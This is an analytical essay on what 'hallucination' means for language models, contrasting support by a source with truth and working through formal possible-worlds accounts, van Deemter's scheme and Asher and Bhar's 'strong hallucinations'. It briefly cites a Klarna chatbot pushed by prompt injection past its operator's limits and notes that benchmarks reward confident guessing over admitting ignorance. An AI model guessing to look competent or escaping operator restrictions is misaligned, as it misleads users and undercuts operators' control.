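# Freedom from hallucination and truth in language model outputs

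## The question and its terms

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a language model output that fails some test of correctness, but people disagree about which test. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes the everyday sense from Merriam-Webster's 2023 entry: "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm." Much of the research literature instead uses the word for content not supported by the text the model was working from, whether or not the content is true.

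Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give an example where the two senses conflict. A model receives a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street in London, and a question asking where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might call this a hallucination, because the answer contradicts the passage it was supposed to convey. A researcher who works on open-domain question answering (general questions, with no document supplied) might say it isn't one, because Holmes really has no address. The two researchers agree on the facts, but the first checks the answer against the passage and the second checks it against the real world.

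Whether an output can be free of hallucination and still be false depends on the definition of hallucination. If hallucination means departure from a source, it can, because an accurate summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. If hallucination means plausible falsehood, an output free of it contains no plausible falsehoods by definition, but someone still has to find out what is true to apply the test. Other definitions use other tests, and it takes some work to see what each implies about truth.

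### How a language model comes to state things

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Training compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next in an enormous body of existing text, then adjusts the model's parameters to make those tokens more probable (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). To produce an answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

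OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) emphasizes that the sentences in the training data aren't labeled true or false. The data are only examples of fluent language. Models can learn spelling and matching parentheses from these examples because both follow consistent patterns, but no pattern predicts something like a pet's birthday. In the research paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

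OpenAI argues that later training stages often fail to remove such guesses because most tests give zero points for "I don't know", while a guess of September 10 has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. So a model will occasionally give a correct birthday by chance.

If a user pastes in an article or a retrieval system fetches web pages, that text also joins the text so far and changes the probabilities of what comes next. Nothing in the basic mechanism compares the finished sentence with the article or with the world. Evaluators or extra software make that comparison, so their results depend heavily on what they compare the sentence with.

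### Claims, sources and support

A single output can be partly right, so evaluators often break it into claims, each a checkable statement taken from the output. What a claim says is its proposition, which philosophers often model as the set of possible worlds where it holds. The claim is true if the actual world is in that set. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a partly right output. One system's summary of a BBC article on the London mayoral race described "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" in 2016. The year is correct, although the article never mentions it. But no Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin exists. The article is about Zac Goldsmith, who was standing against Labour.

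The source is the text or record that an output should draw on, here the BBC article. A source supports a claim if it states or implies that claim. It can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, for example by being about something else. An output is faithful if its source supports all its claims. It is factual if its claims are true, which in practice means that an evaluator judged them against records the evaluator trusts. A reference is whatever the evaluator checks claims against, such as the source, a database, the training data or the facts themselves. "Hallucination" means failing such a check, so the term is unclear unless the writer specifies which check.

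Researchers don't use "factuality" and "faithfulness" consistently. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out that some papers treat the source as the "fact" in "factuality", which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. Ji, Lee and colleagues instead follow Maynez and colleagues in using "fact" to mean a fact about the world.

### Two senses of "grounding"

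"Grounding" is even more confusing, because engineers and philosophers use it for different relations. In engineering, it means support. Google Cloud describes it as connecting model output to "verifiable sources of information" and advertises that it reduces hallucinations, by which it means content that "isn't factual". This moves too quickly from support to truth, because tying an output to a source prevents falsehoods only to the extent that the source is correct.

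Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually use "grounding" to mean the connection between words and the things they stand for. Stevan Harnad gave the standard statement of the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990, illustrating it with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone who knows no language and has only this dictionary can look up one string of characters and find more strings, indefinitely, but can't learn what any of them refers to without contact with the things themselves. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the meaning of many words lies in our experience of the world. For example, people can kick and swallow before they learn the verbs.

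Coelho Mollo and Millière count five senses of "grounding" in the literature and say that researchers often conflate them. Two matter most here. Referential grounding is whatever makes the word "Paris" refer to the city. Epistemic grounding is a link between expressions and information in a knowledge base. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that diagnosed blood infections by searching a store of medical rules, had epistemic grounding, but searching that store could not settle whether its word "infection" referred to infections. From here on, "support" means the engineering relation, and "symbol grounding" means the connection between words and things. Symbol grounding itself has several aspects. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, separates perceptual contact with the world from participation in a community's practice of giving reasons.

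### How the word changed

Ji and colleagues note that in computer vision, "hallucination" first meant useful invention, such as filling in detail to sharpen a low-resolution image.

The sense of "hallucination" that applies to text came from machine translation. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that neural systems given text from an unfamiliar domain "completely sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency", producing sentences that read well but did not carry the meaning of the original. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used "hallucinations" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". This definition did not depend on whether the translation was true, and could not have, because a correct translation of a false sentence is also false.

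Summarization research still checked outputs against the source, but in much finer detail. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if any span of it lacked support in the document. Three annotators marked up summaries of 500 BBC articles, with four system summaries and one by a journalist for each article, or 2,500 pairs in all. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations. The annotators also judged whether the added material was true, and over 90% of it was erroneous. Maynez and colleagues called the rest "factual hallucinations", and the "2016" in the mayoral summary is an example.

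For those systems, checking an output against its source was a decent substitute for checking its truth, because unsupported additions were nearly always wrong. There is no reason to expect this pattern to last. In 2020, the pretrained models, which had been trained on more background text, already made the highest share of true additions. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) treated sorting hallucinated names and other entities into factual and non-factual ones as a separate task.

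Chatbots came later, and they mostly answer without a source document to be faithful to. The word "hallucination" then widened to cover any fluent falsehood, and OpenAI now defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". The older sense is still in use, so two researchers can disagree about whether the Holmes answer is a hallucination.

### Intrinsic, extrinsic, and van Deemter's objection

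According to Ji and colleagues, the most inclusive and standard definition of hallucination is generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They distinguish two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source. For example, an article gives 2019 as the year US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, but the summary gives 2021. Extrinsic hallucinations are claims that the source neither confirms nor refutes. For example, an article mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, and the summary adds that China has started some.

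Extrinsic content can be true, as the survey acknowledges, and even helpful. Intrinsic content can also be true if the source is wrong, though this is easier to miss. Maynez and colleagues allow for this when they write that factual hallucinations may be of either kind. The distinction concerns only how the output relates to the source, so it doesn't show whether the output is true.

Kees van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, argues that it doesn't capture even that relation very well. Suppose a system must turn a database record for a cheap Italian restaurant into a sentence. The outputs "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" and "a veggie restaurant" both count as extrinsic hallucinations, though the second also omits the price and the cuisine. An earlier scheme by Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner separates the two because it tracks omissions. But it puts "a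 veggie restaurant" in the same class as "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", which contradicts the record.

Van Deemter addresses this by checking for logical consequence in both directions. If the output and input each follow from the other, they match. If the output follows from the input but not the reverse, the output is too weak ("an Italian restaurant"). If the input follows from the output but not the reverse, the output is too strong, as with the veggie Italian place. If neither follows from the other, they are either independent or contradictory, which are separate categories. This scheme is tidier, but van Deemter acknowledges that the truth of the output in the real world "has not been a consideration".

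The question of truth tends to return. In a pilot study on commercial advertisements, van Deemter's group found sentences praising a place's "amazing atmosphere", which no database record implies. They encouraged annotators to accept these because nobody could easily prove them false in court. Van Deemter concedes that this arguably replaces the question of whether the output follows from the input with the question of whether it is true.

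Open-ended questions raise a worse difficulty because it's hard to say what the input is. The question itself supports hardly any answer to it. If the input includes everything that shaped the response, including the training data, then every output is supported, because the training data contains contradictions and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Van Deemter notes that this approach would need a paraconsistent logic, which tolerates inconsistency, and would complicate the idea of an output "following from" an input.

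### Four combinations

Whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true are separate questions, so there are four combinations of answers. In the table, "not supported" covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't address.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | A textbook gives water's boiling point at sea level as 100 °C. The output repeats this. | A document puts the boiling point at 100 °C at every altitude. The output gives 100 °C for the summit of Everest. |
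| **Not supported** | A passage describes water as having a smell. The output is that water is odorless. | The textbook covers only boiling. The output adds that water freezes at 10 °C. |

The Everest example comes from *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025); the real figure on Everest is near 70 °C. The odorless water example comes from *FaithBench*, a benchmark for summaries by Bao, Li and colleagues (2024). Few people object to outputs in the top left cell, and those in the bottom right are hallucinations in both main senses of the word. The rest of this report is about the other two cells, supported but false and true but unsupported, where freedom from hallucination and truth differ.

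How an evaluator treats these mixed cells can change the results substantially. Bao and colleagues had annotators label unsupported content "benign" when world knowledge, common sense or reasoning backed it up and a reader would accept it. On their deliberately difficult sample, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained an "unwanted" hallucination, which put it fourth among ten models of the time. When benign and questionable cases in the same summaries were also counted, the figure rose to 84% and the model tied for seventh.

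*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states two criteria that question-answering benchmarks still tend to mix up. Let $R$ be the benchmark's reference answers, and let $R \models c$ mean that they provide sufficient evidence for claim $c$. On the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim with $R \not\models c$. On the factual-correctness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains a claim that $R$ contradicts, or a specific claim (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail the references don't support is therefore a hallucination on the first criterion but not on the second. Across 900 answers that humans had labeled for factual correctness, automated judges mostly agreed better with the human labels when the judges' instructions used the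 second criterion.

Even the second criterion isn't purely about truth. Under it, any answer that contradicts the reference answer $R$ counts as a hallucination, including a true answer when $R$ is mistaken.

Kalai and colleagues can switch between the two senses more safely than most. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and prove a lower bound on how often a model will produce errors. They then observe that the bound also applies under the rival definition, on which a hallucination is output that isn't grounded in the training data or prompt. This works because they assume that the training data contain no errors. Correct data can't support a false claim, so every falsehood is also unsupported. They acknowledge that real training text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths".

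## Supported by sources, false in the actual world

A source can fully support a false claim, such as the claim that water boils at 100 °C on Everest. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, by Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé (December 2025), gives a formal account of how this happens. The paper is mainly about symbol grounding, but it defines both hallucination and truth in terms of sets of possible worlds, so we can work out exactly how the two are related.

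### Propositions as sets of worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could be. History could have gone differently in countless ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* describes the actual world as "only one among many possible worlds."

Nobody can write down a complete world, so worked examples consider only a few questions. Suppose the only questions are whether $p$, "the bridge opened in 1932", and $q$, "the bridge is 503 meters long", are true. There are then four possible worlds, one for each combination of answers.

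| World | Opened in 1932? | 503 meters long? |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | Yes | Yes |
| $w_2$ | Yes | No |
| $w_3$ | No | Yes |
| $w_4$ | No | No |

The proposition $p$ is the set of worlds where the bridge opened in 1932, $\{w_1, w_2\}$, and $q$ is $\{w_1, w_3\}$. "Not $p$" is everything outside $p$, $\{w_3, w_4\}$. "$p$ and $q$" is the overlap, $\{w_1\}$, and "$p$ or $q$" is the union, $\{w_1, w_2, w_3\}$. One proposition implies another if every world in the first is also in the second, so $p$ implies "$p$ or $q$". A contradiction holds in no world, so it is the empty set. Four worlds make $2^4 = 16$ possible propositions.

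### Two routes to an answer

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé start from an epistemic situation $h$, meaning a person with a question, background knowledge and a goal. They compare two ways of getting from $h$ to propositions.

On the human route, the person consults content (books, articles, websites) and interprets it. $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set of propositions that a suitably idealized person could draw from reliable content this way.

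To get an answer from the model, a person writes a prompt, software turns it into tokens, the trained model generates an output, and a person interprets that output. $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set of propositions that result from this interpretation. For example, the output "Paris" is only a string of five letters until a reader, knowing the question, interprets it as the claim that Paris is the capital of France.

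Every step on either route can connect one input to several outputs. A question can lead to several books, a sentence can have several readings, and a prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The paper therefore uses relations instead of functions, which allow only one output per input. A proposition belongs to $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ if at least one plausible reading of some content the person might consult yields it.

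The model is free of hallucination in situation $h$ if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h).$$

$H^*$ is the set of all situations in which every proposition from the model's route is also available on the human route.

Taken literally, the condition is extremely strict, because the relations record only whether an outcome is possible and discard its probability. A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so unrestricted sampling could produce almost any sentence, and $H^*$ would be nearly empty. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé write that $H^*$ is "typically large", which makes sense only if the software discards unlikely tokens or if $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ covers a single answer. Their examples use single answers, as do the ones below. They mention keeping the probabilities as a possible extension.

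### How a falsehood passes the check

Truth is a separate condition. For a proposition $P$ it is $w^* \in P$, where $w^*$ is the actual world.

Suppose the model doesn't hallucinate in situation $h$, but its output includes a false proposition $P$. Since $P$ is in $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$, and everything in $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is in $P_{\text{human}}(h)$, $P$ is in $P_{\text{human}}(h)$. So the falsehood was already available to a person in $h$, and the model didn't introduce it.

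This derivation never uses the assumption that $P$ is false, so it works equally well for true outputs. Freedom from hallucination guarantees truth in a situation exactly when $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ contains no falsehoods. The guarantee holds in that case because every subset of $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is also free of falsehoods. But if the set contains even one falsehood, a model could output only that and still pass the check.

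Suppose an encyclopedia gives the bridge's year as 1932 and its length as 503 meters, and the person accepts both, so $P_{\text{human}}(h) = \{p, q\}$. Suppose also that the length is right but the year is wrong, so $w^* = w_3$. Four short outputs then cover the four combinations of supported or unsupported and true or false.

| Output | Worlds | In $P_{\text{human}}(h)$? | Contains $w_3$? | Result |
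|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $\{w_1, w_2\}$ | Yes | No | Not a hallucination, but false |
| not $p$ | $\{w_3, w_4\}$ | No | Yes | A hallucination, but true |
| $q$ | $\{w_1, w_3\}$ | Yes | Yes | Not a hallucination, and true |
| not $q$ | $\{w_2, w_4\}$ | No | No | A hallucination, and false |

If the actual world were $w_1$, the encyclopedia would be right about everything and the truth values of the first two outputs would flip. The verdicts on hallucination would stay the same, because that check doesn't involve $w^*$.

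The "not $p$" row is awkward because a model that corrected the encyclopedia's date would be hallucinating, while one that copied the mistake would not. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé accept this. In a footnote, they equate hallucinations with unwarranted statements rather than untrue ones, and they allow for "accidental truth". But if the training data included a better history of the bridge, the correction might not be accidental, and it would lack warrant only relative to the encyclopedia.

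### Photosynthesis, Air Canada and Klarna

In the paper's example, a user, Alice, asks for the primary inputs of photosynthesis. The human route yields three propositions, for light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and CO₂" passes because both are in the set, even though water is missing. "Light, CO₂ and soil" fails because soil is not in the set. If the definition required the answer to match the set exactly, the first answer would also fail, and Floridi, Jia and Tohmé chose inclusion partly to avoid this. On van Deemter's scheme, the first answer would simply be too weak.

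In other words, omissions alone don't make an output a hallucination. But whether this answer is one depends on how someone reads it. Alice asked for *the* primary inputs, and many people would take "light and CO₂" as a complete list. On that reading, the output includes the proposition that there are no other primary inputs, which is false and isn't in the set, so the answer would be a hallucination.

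In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares (reduced fares for people traveling because of a death in the family). According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot answered that people who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's web page on bereavement travel ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied, but didn't get the reduced fare.

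Floridi, Jia and Tohmé treat the web page as the content of the human route. The page doesn't contain the policy the chatbot gave, so the answer is a hallucination. They appear to have swapped their labels for the two policies, since they attach "refund-after-flight" to the airline's real policy when it describes what the chatbot offered. This doesn't change the verdict. They add that an answer fails whether it replaces the real policy with an invented one or gives both. The answer Moffatt received came close to giving both, because the words "bereavement fares" linked to the page with the real policy.

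The Air Canada case is less useful than it looks for separating hallucination from falsehood. An airline's policy is largely whatever is written in its official documents, so contradicting them is nearly the same as being wrong about the policy. The year a bridge opened, by contrast, doesn't depend on what is written in an encyclopedia. It is also unclear whether a language model was involved, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used.

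The formal account takes for granted that someone has already decided which of a company's conflicting statements count as reliable content. Without that decision, no one can write down $P_{\text{human}}(h)$, and in Moffatt's case the choice was in dispute. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its site. The Civil Resolution Tribunal answered that the airline hadn't explained why the page with that policy was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

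The opposite case is an answer that is true but unsupported. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024) reports that a user got the customer service chatbot of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, to write code. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé reason that Klarna's support material contains nothing about programming, so the human route yields only the proposition that the bot handles Klarna services. The bot's advice about Python was "factually correct" in substance, but the human route does not yield it, so it counts as a hallucination.

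Other writers don't classify the Klarna case as hallucination. The Pragmatic Engineer, which uses "hallucinate" to mean coming up with something incorrect, found no examples in 15 minutes of probing. It attributes the code to prompt injection, in which a user words a message to get around the operator's restrictions. Evidently AI's *LLM hallucinations and failures* (2024), which Floridi, Jia and Tohmé cite for the case, lists it under unintended behavior, separately from hallucinations. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé think it a strength that their definition covers both Air Canada and Klarna. But the definition doesn't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, and anyone deciding whether to believe an answer needs that distinction. A person who relies on a wrong refund policy loses money, unlike someone who relies on correct Python advice.

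### Refusals and ambiguous prompts

On this account, a refusal yields no propositions, so $P_{\text{AI}}(h) = \varnothing$. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a refusal is never a hallucination. A model that refused every question would therefore have $H^* = H$, which Floridi, Jia and Tohmé call complete soundness. In their Klarna example, however, they treat a refusal as a proposition about what the bot handles. If that were the general rule, "I can't help with that" would be a hallucination in reply to Alice, whose set contains only light, carbon dioxide and water.

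Ambiguous prompts get a more careful treatment. Suppose a tourist and an engineer both type "Tell me about the bridge". The tourist would have looked up the opening date and the length, $\{p, q\}$. The engineer would have looked up the length and the number of lanes, $\{q, m\}$, where $m$ is "it has six lanes". The model receives the same text from both, so an answer is safe for both only if it stays within the overlap, $\{q\}$. In general, for a prompt $c'$, the safe propositions are those common to every situation that could have produced it:

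$$\bigcap_{h \,:\, \text{prompt}(h) = c'} P_{\text{human}}(h).$$

In category theory, this construction is called a right Kan extension. Here it gives the largest set of outputs a model could produce for each prompt without going beyond the human route for anyone. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé prove that an answer inside the intersection is free of hallucination for every person who might have typed the prompt. The converse requires each prompt to come from only one situation. Otherwise an answer such as $p$ can be free of hallucination for the tourist and still lie outside the intersection.

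The intersection can easily be empty. If people in two cities ask when "the bridge" opened, their sets may not overlap, and then only a refusal passes. A sensible reply that gives a date for each bridge would fail unless both dates were in both sets.

The intersection, which Floridi, Jia and Tohmé describe as the "common truths shared by all interpretations", does not filter out falsehoods either. If everyone who types the prompt would consult the same mistaken encyclopedia, its mistake is in every set and therefore in the intersection.

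### Unique agreement and knowledge

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé also define a stricter kind of success, unique agreement. Take the propositions from each route and find the worlds they pick out, $W_{\text{human}}(h)$ and $W_{\text{AI}}(h)$. The situation belongs to $H^!$ if both routes pick out the same single world:

$$W_{\text{human}}(h) = W_{\text{AI}}(h) = \{w\} \text{ for some } w.$$

For the bridge, both routes would have to settle both the date and the length, and settle them the same way.

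They "expect" that $H^! \subseteq H^*$, which would mean that unique agreement rules out hallucination. Whether the inclusion holds depends on how a set of propositions picks out worlds. Suppose the encyclopedia gives the date and the length in separate sentences, so $P_{\text{human}}(h) = \{p, q\}$, and the model puts them in one sentence, so $P_{\text{AI}}(h) = \{p \text{ and } q\}$.

If we keep the worlds where all the propositions hold, both routes lead to $\{w_1\}$, so there is unique agreement. But "$p$ and $q$" is a different proposition from $p$ and from $q$, so it isn't in $P_{\text{human}}(h)$. The model has hallucinated by joining two of the encyclopedia's sentences with "and", and the expectation fails.

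We could instead collect every world where at least one of the propositions holds, which is how relations ordinarily combine. The encyclopedia then picks out $\{w_1, w_2, w_3\}$, so there is no unique agreement and the counterexample goes away. Setting contradictions aside, the expectation is now correct, because if a route picks out only $w$, each of its propositions must be exactly $\{w\}$. But hardly any source would qualify, since each of its sentences would have to settle every relevant question by itself.

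The paper uses unique agreement to identify when an output is knowledge. In its terms, content is meaningful output, information is true content, and knowledge is information with adequate justification, leaving aside lucky cases and radical skepticism. An experience relation $x$ connects a person's situation to the worlds compatible with it. If someone is unsure what color snow is, $x(h)$ might contain a world with white snow and a world with gray snow. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé's proposition is that if $h$ is in $H^!$ and $x(h) = \{w^*\}$, the output is knowledge.

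They call the proof trivial, but it needs another premise, because unique agreement requires both routes to agree on *some* world, and the proof takes this world to be $w^*$. Suppose the encyclopedia's entry and the model's output are both the single sentence "$p$ and $q$", and the person asking was at the opening in 1933 and has measured the bridge. Both routes agree on $w_1$, but the person's experience rules out every world except $w_3$, the actual world. The stated conditions hold, yet the output is false, so it can't be knowledge.

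Adding the premise that the agreed world is $w^*$ fixes this, but the result still covers very few cases of interest. If $x(h) = \{w^*\}$, the person's experience has already ruled out every other relevant world, so they had no need to ask.

### Membership and implication

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé call their condition "entailment", but it is considerably stricter than entailment. One proposition entails another when the second is true in every world where the first is true. Their condition requires every proposition in the output to be a member of $P_{\text{human}}(h)$, so a proposition that follows from the members but isn't one itself fails the condition.

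The encyclopedia implies the output "$p$ or $q$", which follows from $p$ alone and from $q$ alone. The output is also true, because $w_3$ is in $\{w_1, w_2, w_3\}$. But it counts as a hallucination because it is neither $p$ nor $q$. Likewise, if a source gives 1932 and the model answers "in the 1930s", the model has hallucinated.

One could defend the definition by saying that $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ contains whatever an idealized person *could* draw from the content, including "$p$ or $q$". This doesn't match the paper's examples, where Alice's set has exactly three members. Still, it suggests repairing the definition by closing $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ under logical consequence, which means adding everything that its members jointly imply.

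With the repair, the encyclopedia supports the 8 propositions, out of 16, that contain $w_1$, including "$p$ or $q$" and "$p$ and $q$". Only 4 of these 8 contain $w_3$, so half of what the encyclopedia supports is false. Of the 8 propositions it doesn't support, 4 are true.

The even split isn't peculiar to this example. For any finite number of worlds, let $S$ be the set of worlds where everything in the source holds. The source implies exactly those propositions that contain all of $S$. If $w^*$ is in $S$, they are all true. If it isn't, each of them consists of $S$ plus some selection of the remaining worlds, and exactly half of the possible selections include $w^*$. So a single mistake makes half of a source's logical consequences false. (This isn't an estimate of how often real answers are wrong. Most of these consequences are things nobody would ever write, such as "the bridge opened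 in 1932 or it isn't 503 meters long".)

The repair fails when sources disagree. If a second encyclopedia denies the 1932 date, then $P_{\text{human}}(h) = \{p, \text{not } p, q\}$. No world satisfies all three, so $S$ is empty. The empty set is a subset of every proposition, so all 16 propositions are supported and hallucination is impossible. Van Deemter raised the same problem about counting training data as input. It applies here because Floridi, Jia and Tohmé explicitly let the human route yield contradictory propositions. Without the repair, contradictory sources don't make every proposition supported, but $p$ and "not $p$" both pass, so a model can assert both without hallucinating.

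A compromise is to work out the consequences of each encyclopedia separately and then pool them. The first supports 8 propositions and the second adds 2 more, so 10 of the 16 pass, and "not $q$" still fails, as it should. But then an answer can't combine information from two sources. If one book gives the year the bridge opened and another lists the city's mayors by year, naming the mayor at the bridge's opening counts as a hallucination.

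Mathematics causes a different problem. If propositions are sets of worlds, two claims that hold in exactly the same worlds are the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls such claims necessarily equivalent. "$7 \times 8 = 54$" and "$7 \times 8 = 63$" both hold in no world, so both are the empty set. If a textbook contains the first as a misprint, a language model that outputs the second isn't hallucinating under this account, even if no source contains the second. I think the account shouldn't be applied to arithmetic without a finer-grained notion of a proposition.

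### Reliable content that contains untruths

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé are inconsistent about how good the human benchmark is supposed to be. They define $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ by what a person could draw from "reliable content" and call it the ground truth, but they also write that this content "may contain untruths", like any real collection of texts. Later they describe an output that passes the check as "correct, well-grounded". They also describe hallucinations as yielding propositions that are "untrue or meaningless", which conflicts with their footnote on accidental truth.

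A non-hallucinated output can be false if, and only if, reliable content can contain falsehoods about the question at hand. The bridge example and the derivation both depend on the assumption that it can.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé anticipate this and reply that the condition is deliberately a "relative check against this human benchmark", that external truth is a separate matter which the possible worlds represent, and that their results don't depend on the choice. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* takes a similar position more openly. Its "ground truth" is a function that assigns each question the knowledge *labeled* as the correct answer, because assuming a perfect oracle for every question would be naive. Its impossibility result is meant to hold regardless of how well the labels match the facts.

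The reply successfully defends the definition. A relative check is the right way to find out whether a model introduced an error or inherited it, and the derivation above holds for any benchmark. But the reply doesn't justify calling an output "correct" because it passes. That requires checking whether the benchmark is right, for example by looking up the bridge's opening in a newspaper of the time.

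### Errors that no world could make right

Some errors can be caught without a benchmark or any facts because they would be wrong in any world. Asher and Bhar (2024) call these "strong hallucinations" in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*. The false claim $p$ is not a strong hallucination, because it would have been true if the actual world had been $w_1$ or $w_2$ instead of $w_3$.

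They define strong hallucination with probabilities. Let $\mu(c \mid E)$ be the probability that the model gives to claim $c$ in context $E$, and let $P_w(c \mid E)$ be the objective probability of $c$ if $w$ were the actual world. The model strongly hallucinates that $c$ if $\mu(c \mid E)$ differs significantly from $P_w(c \mid E)$ for *every* possible world $w$. For ordinary hallucination, they compare the model's probability only with the objective probability in the actual world, and they also require the model's probability for the evidence to be wrong.

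The simplest case is a set of claims that can't all be true, such as "the bridge opened in 1932" and "the bridge did not open in 1932". Their conjunction is the empty set of worlds, so it is false whatever the facts are. A refusal, by contrast, contains nothing that could be false, because it is an empty set of *propositions*.

Asher and Bhar gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the premise "A young girl rides her bike" and the hypothesis "This little girl is riding her bike". They asked whether the hypothesis could be true if the premise was, and whether it could be false. They told the model to answer "entailment" if the hypothesis couldn't be false, and "neutral" if it could be either true or false. The model answered that the hypothesis could be true and could not be false, but then concluded "neutral", which is wrong under those instructions whatever the facts about the girl.

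BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in a missing word, were also tested on 51 pairs of sentences with and without "not". The large version of RoBERTa filled the gap with the same word in both sentences in 32 pairs, and the large version of BERT did so in 30. For example, "school" filled the gap in both "A teacher is most likely teaching at a ___" and "A teacher is not most likely teaching at a ___".

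Asher and Bhar go further and prove that every language model of this kind must strongly hallucinate. Any objective distribution gives a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. A language model divides its probability among all possible strings, so the probabilities of the two sentences add up to less than 1 and can't match those of any possible world. The mathematics is fine, but I'm not convinced that it shows much about what models output. A model may give a low probability to "the bridge opened in 1932" and to its negation because most text is about something else. It would meet the definition without contradicting itself. The proof does show that the probability of a sentence isn't a degree of belief in what the sentence expresses.

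A strong hallucination can also pass the check against a human benchmark. Asher and Bhar write that strong hallucinations contradict every possible source, but this holds only for consistent sources. When the two encyclopedias disagree, a model that asserts both "$p$" and "not $p$" passes Floridi, Jia and Tohmé's original check, because each claim is in $P_{\text{human}}(h)$, even though one of them must be false. The model can avoid contradicting itself by attributing each claim to its source, since "the first encyclopedia gives 1932 and the second denies it" is consistent and, in this case, true.

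Asher and Bhar calculate the probability of a negative sentence by subtracting the model's probability for the positive sentence from 1, instead of asking the model about the negative sentence directly. In their example, a model gives 0.8 to Paris as the capital of France, 0.15 to Toulouse and 0.05 to Marseille. "The capital of France is not Marseille" then gets 0.95, and "the capital of France is not Paris" gets 0.2. On the 51 pairs, this method eliminated the repeated words. But if a model gave 0.8 to Marseille and 0.05 to Paris, the same subtraction would give 0.95 to "the capital of France is not Paris", which is coherent with the model's other probabilities but false.

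## Whether a model's words refer and can be true

A string of letters is not itself a proposition, so it must express one before anyone can check whether that proposition contains the actual world $w^*$. If a model's outputs only resemble sentences, they are neither true nor false, and OpenAI's phrase "plausible but false statements" doesn't describe any of them. Some philosophers hold roughly this view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write. The question here is narrower, because words can have meaning even if the machine that printed them understands nothing, as the words on a photocopy do.

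### Reference, truth conditions and Tarski's schema

In "Paris is the capital of France", "Paris" refers to a city, "France" refers to a country, and "is the capital of" picks out a relation between them. The sentence is true if that city stands in that relation to that country. Philosophers call this the sentence's truth condition, and the possible worlds that meet it make up the proposition the sentence expresses.

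Truth conditions depend on reference. Someone in Texas may use "Paris" for a town there, and with that reference the same string is false.

The logician Alfred Tarski connected sentences to facts through a schema, which *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) gives in this form: the sentence "P" is true if and only if P. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" is true if and only if Paris is the capital of France. The same words appear twice, but the left side is about a sentence and the right side is about a city. The difference is easier to see when the sentence is in German: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Only someone who knows what the German sentence means can fill in the right side. The schema therefore assumes that the sentence has a meaning, and whether a model's output has meaning is the point in dispute.

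### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

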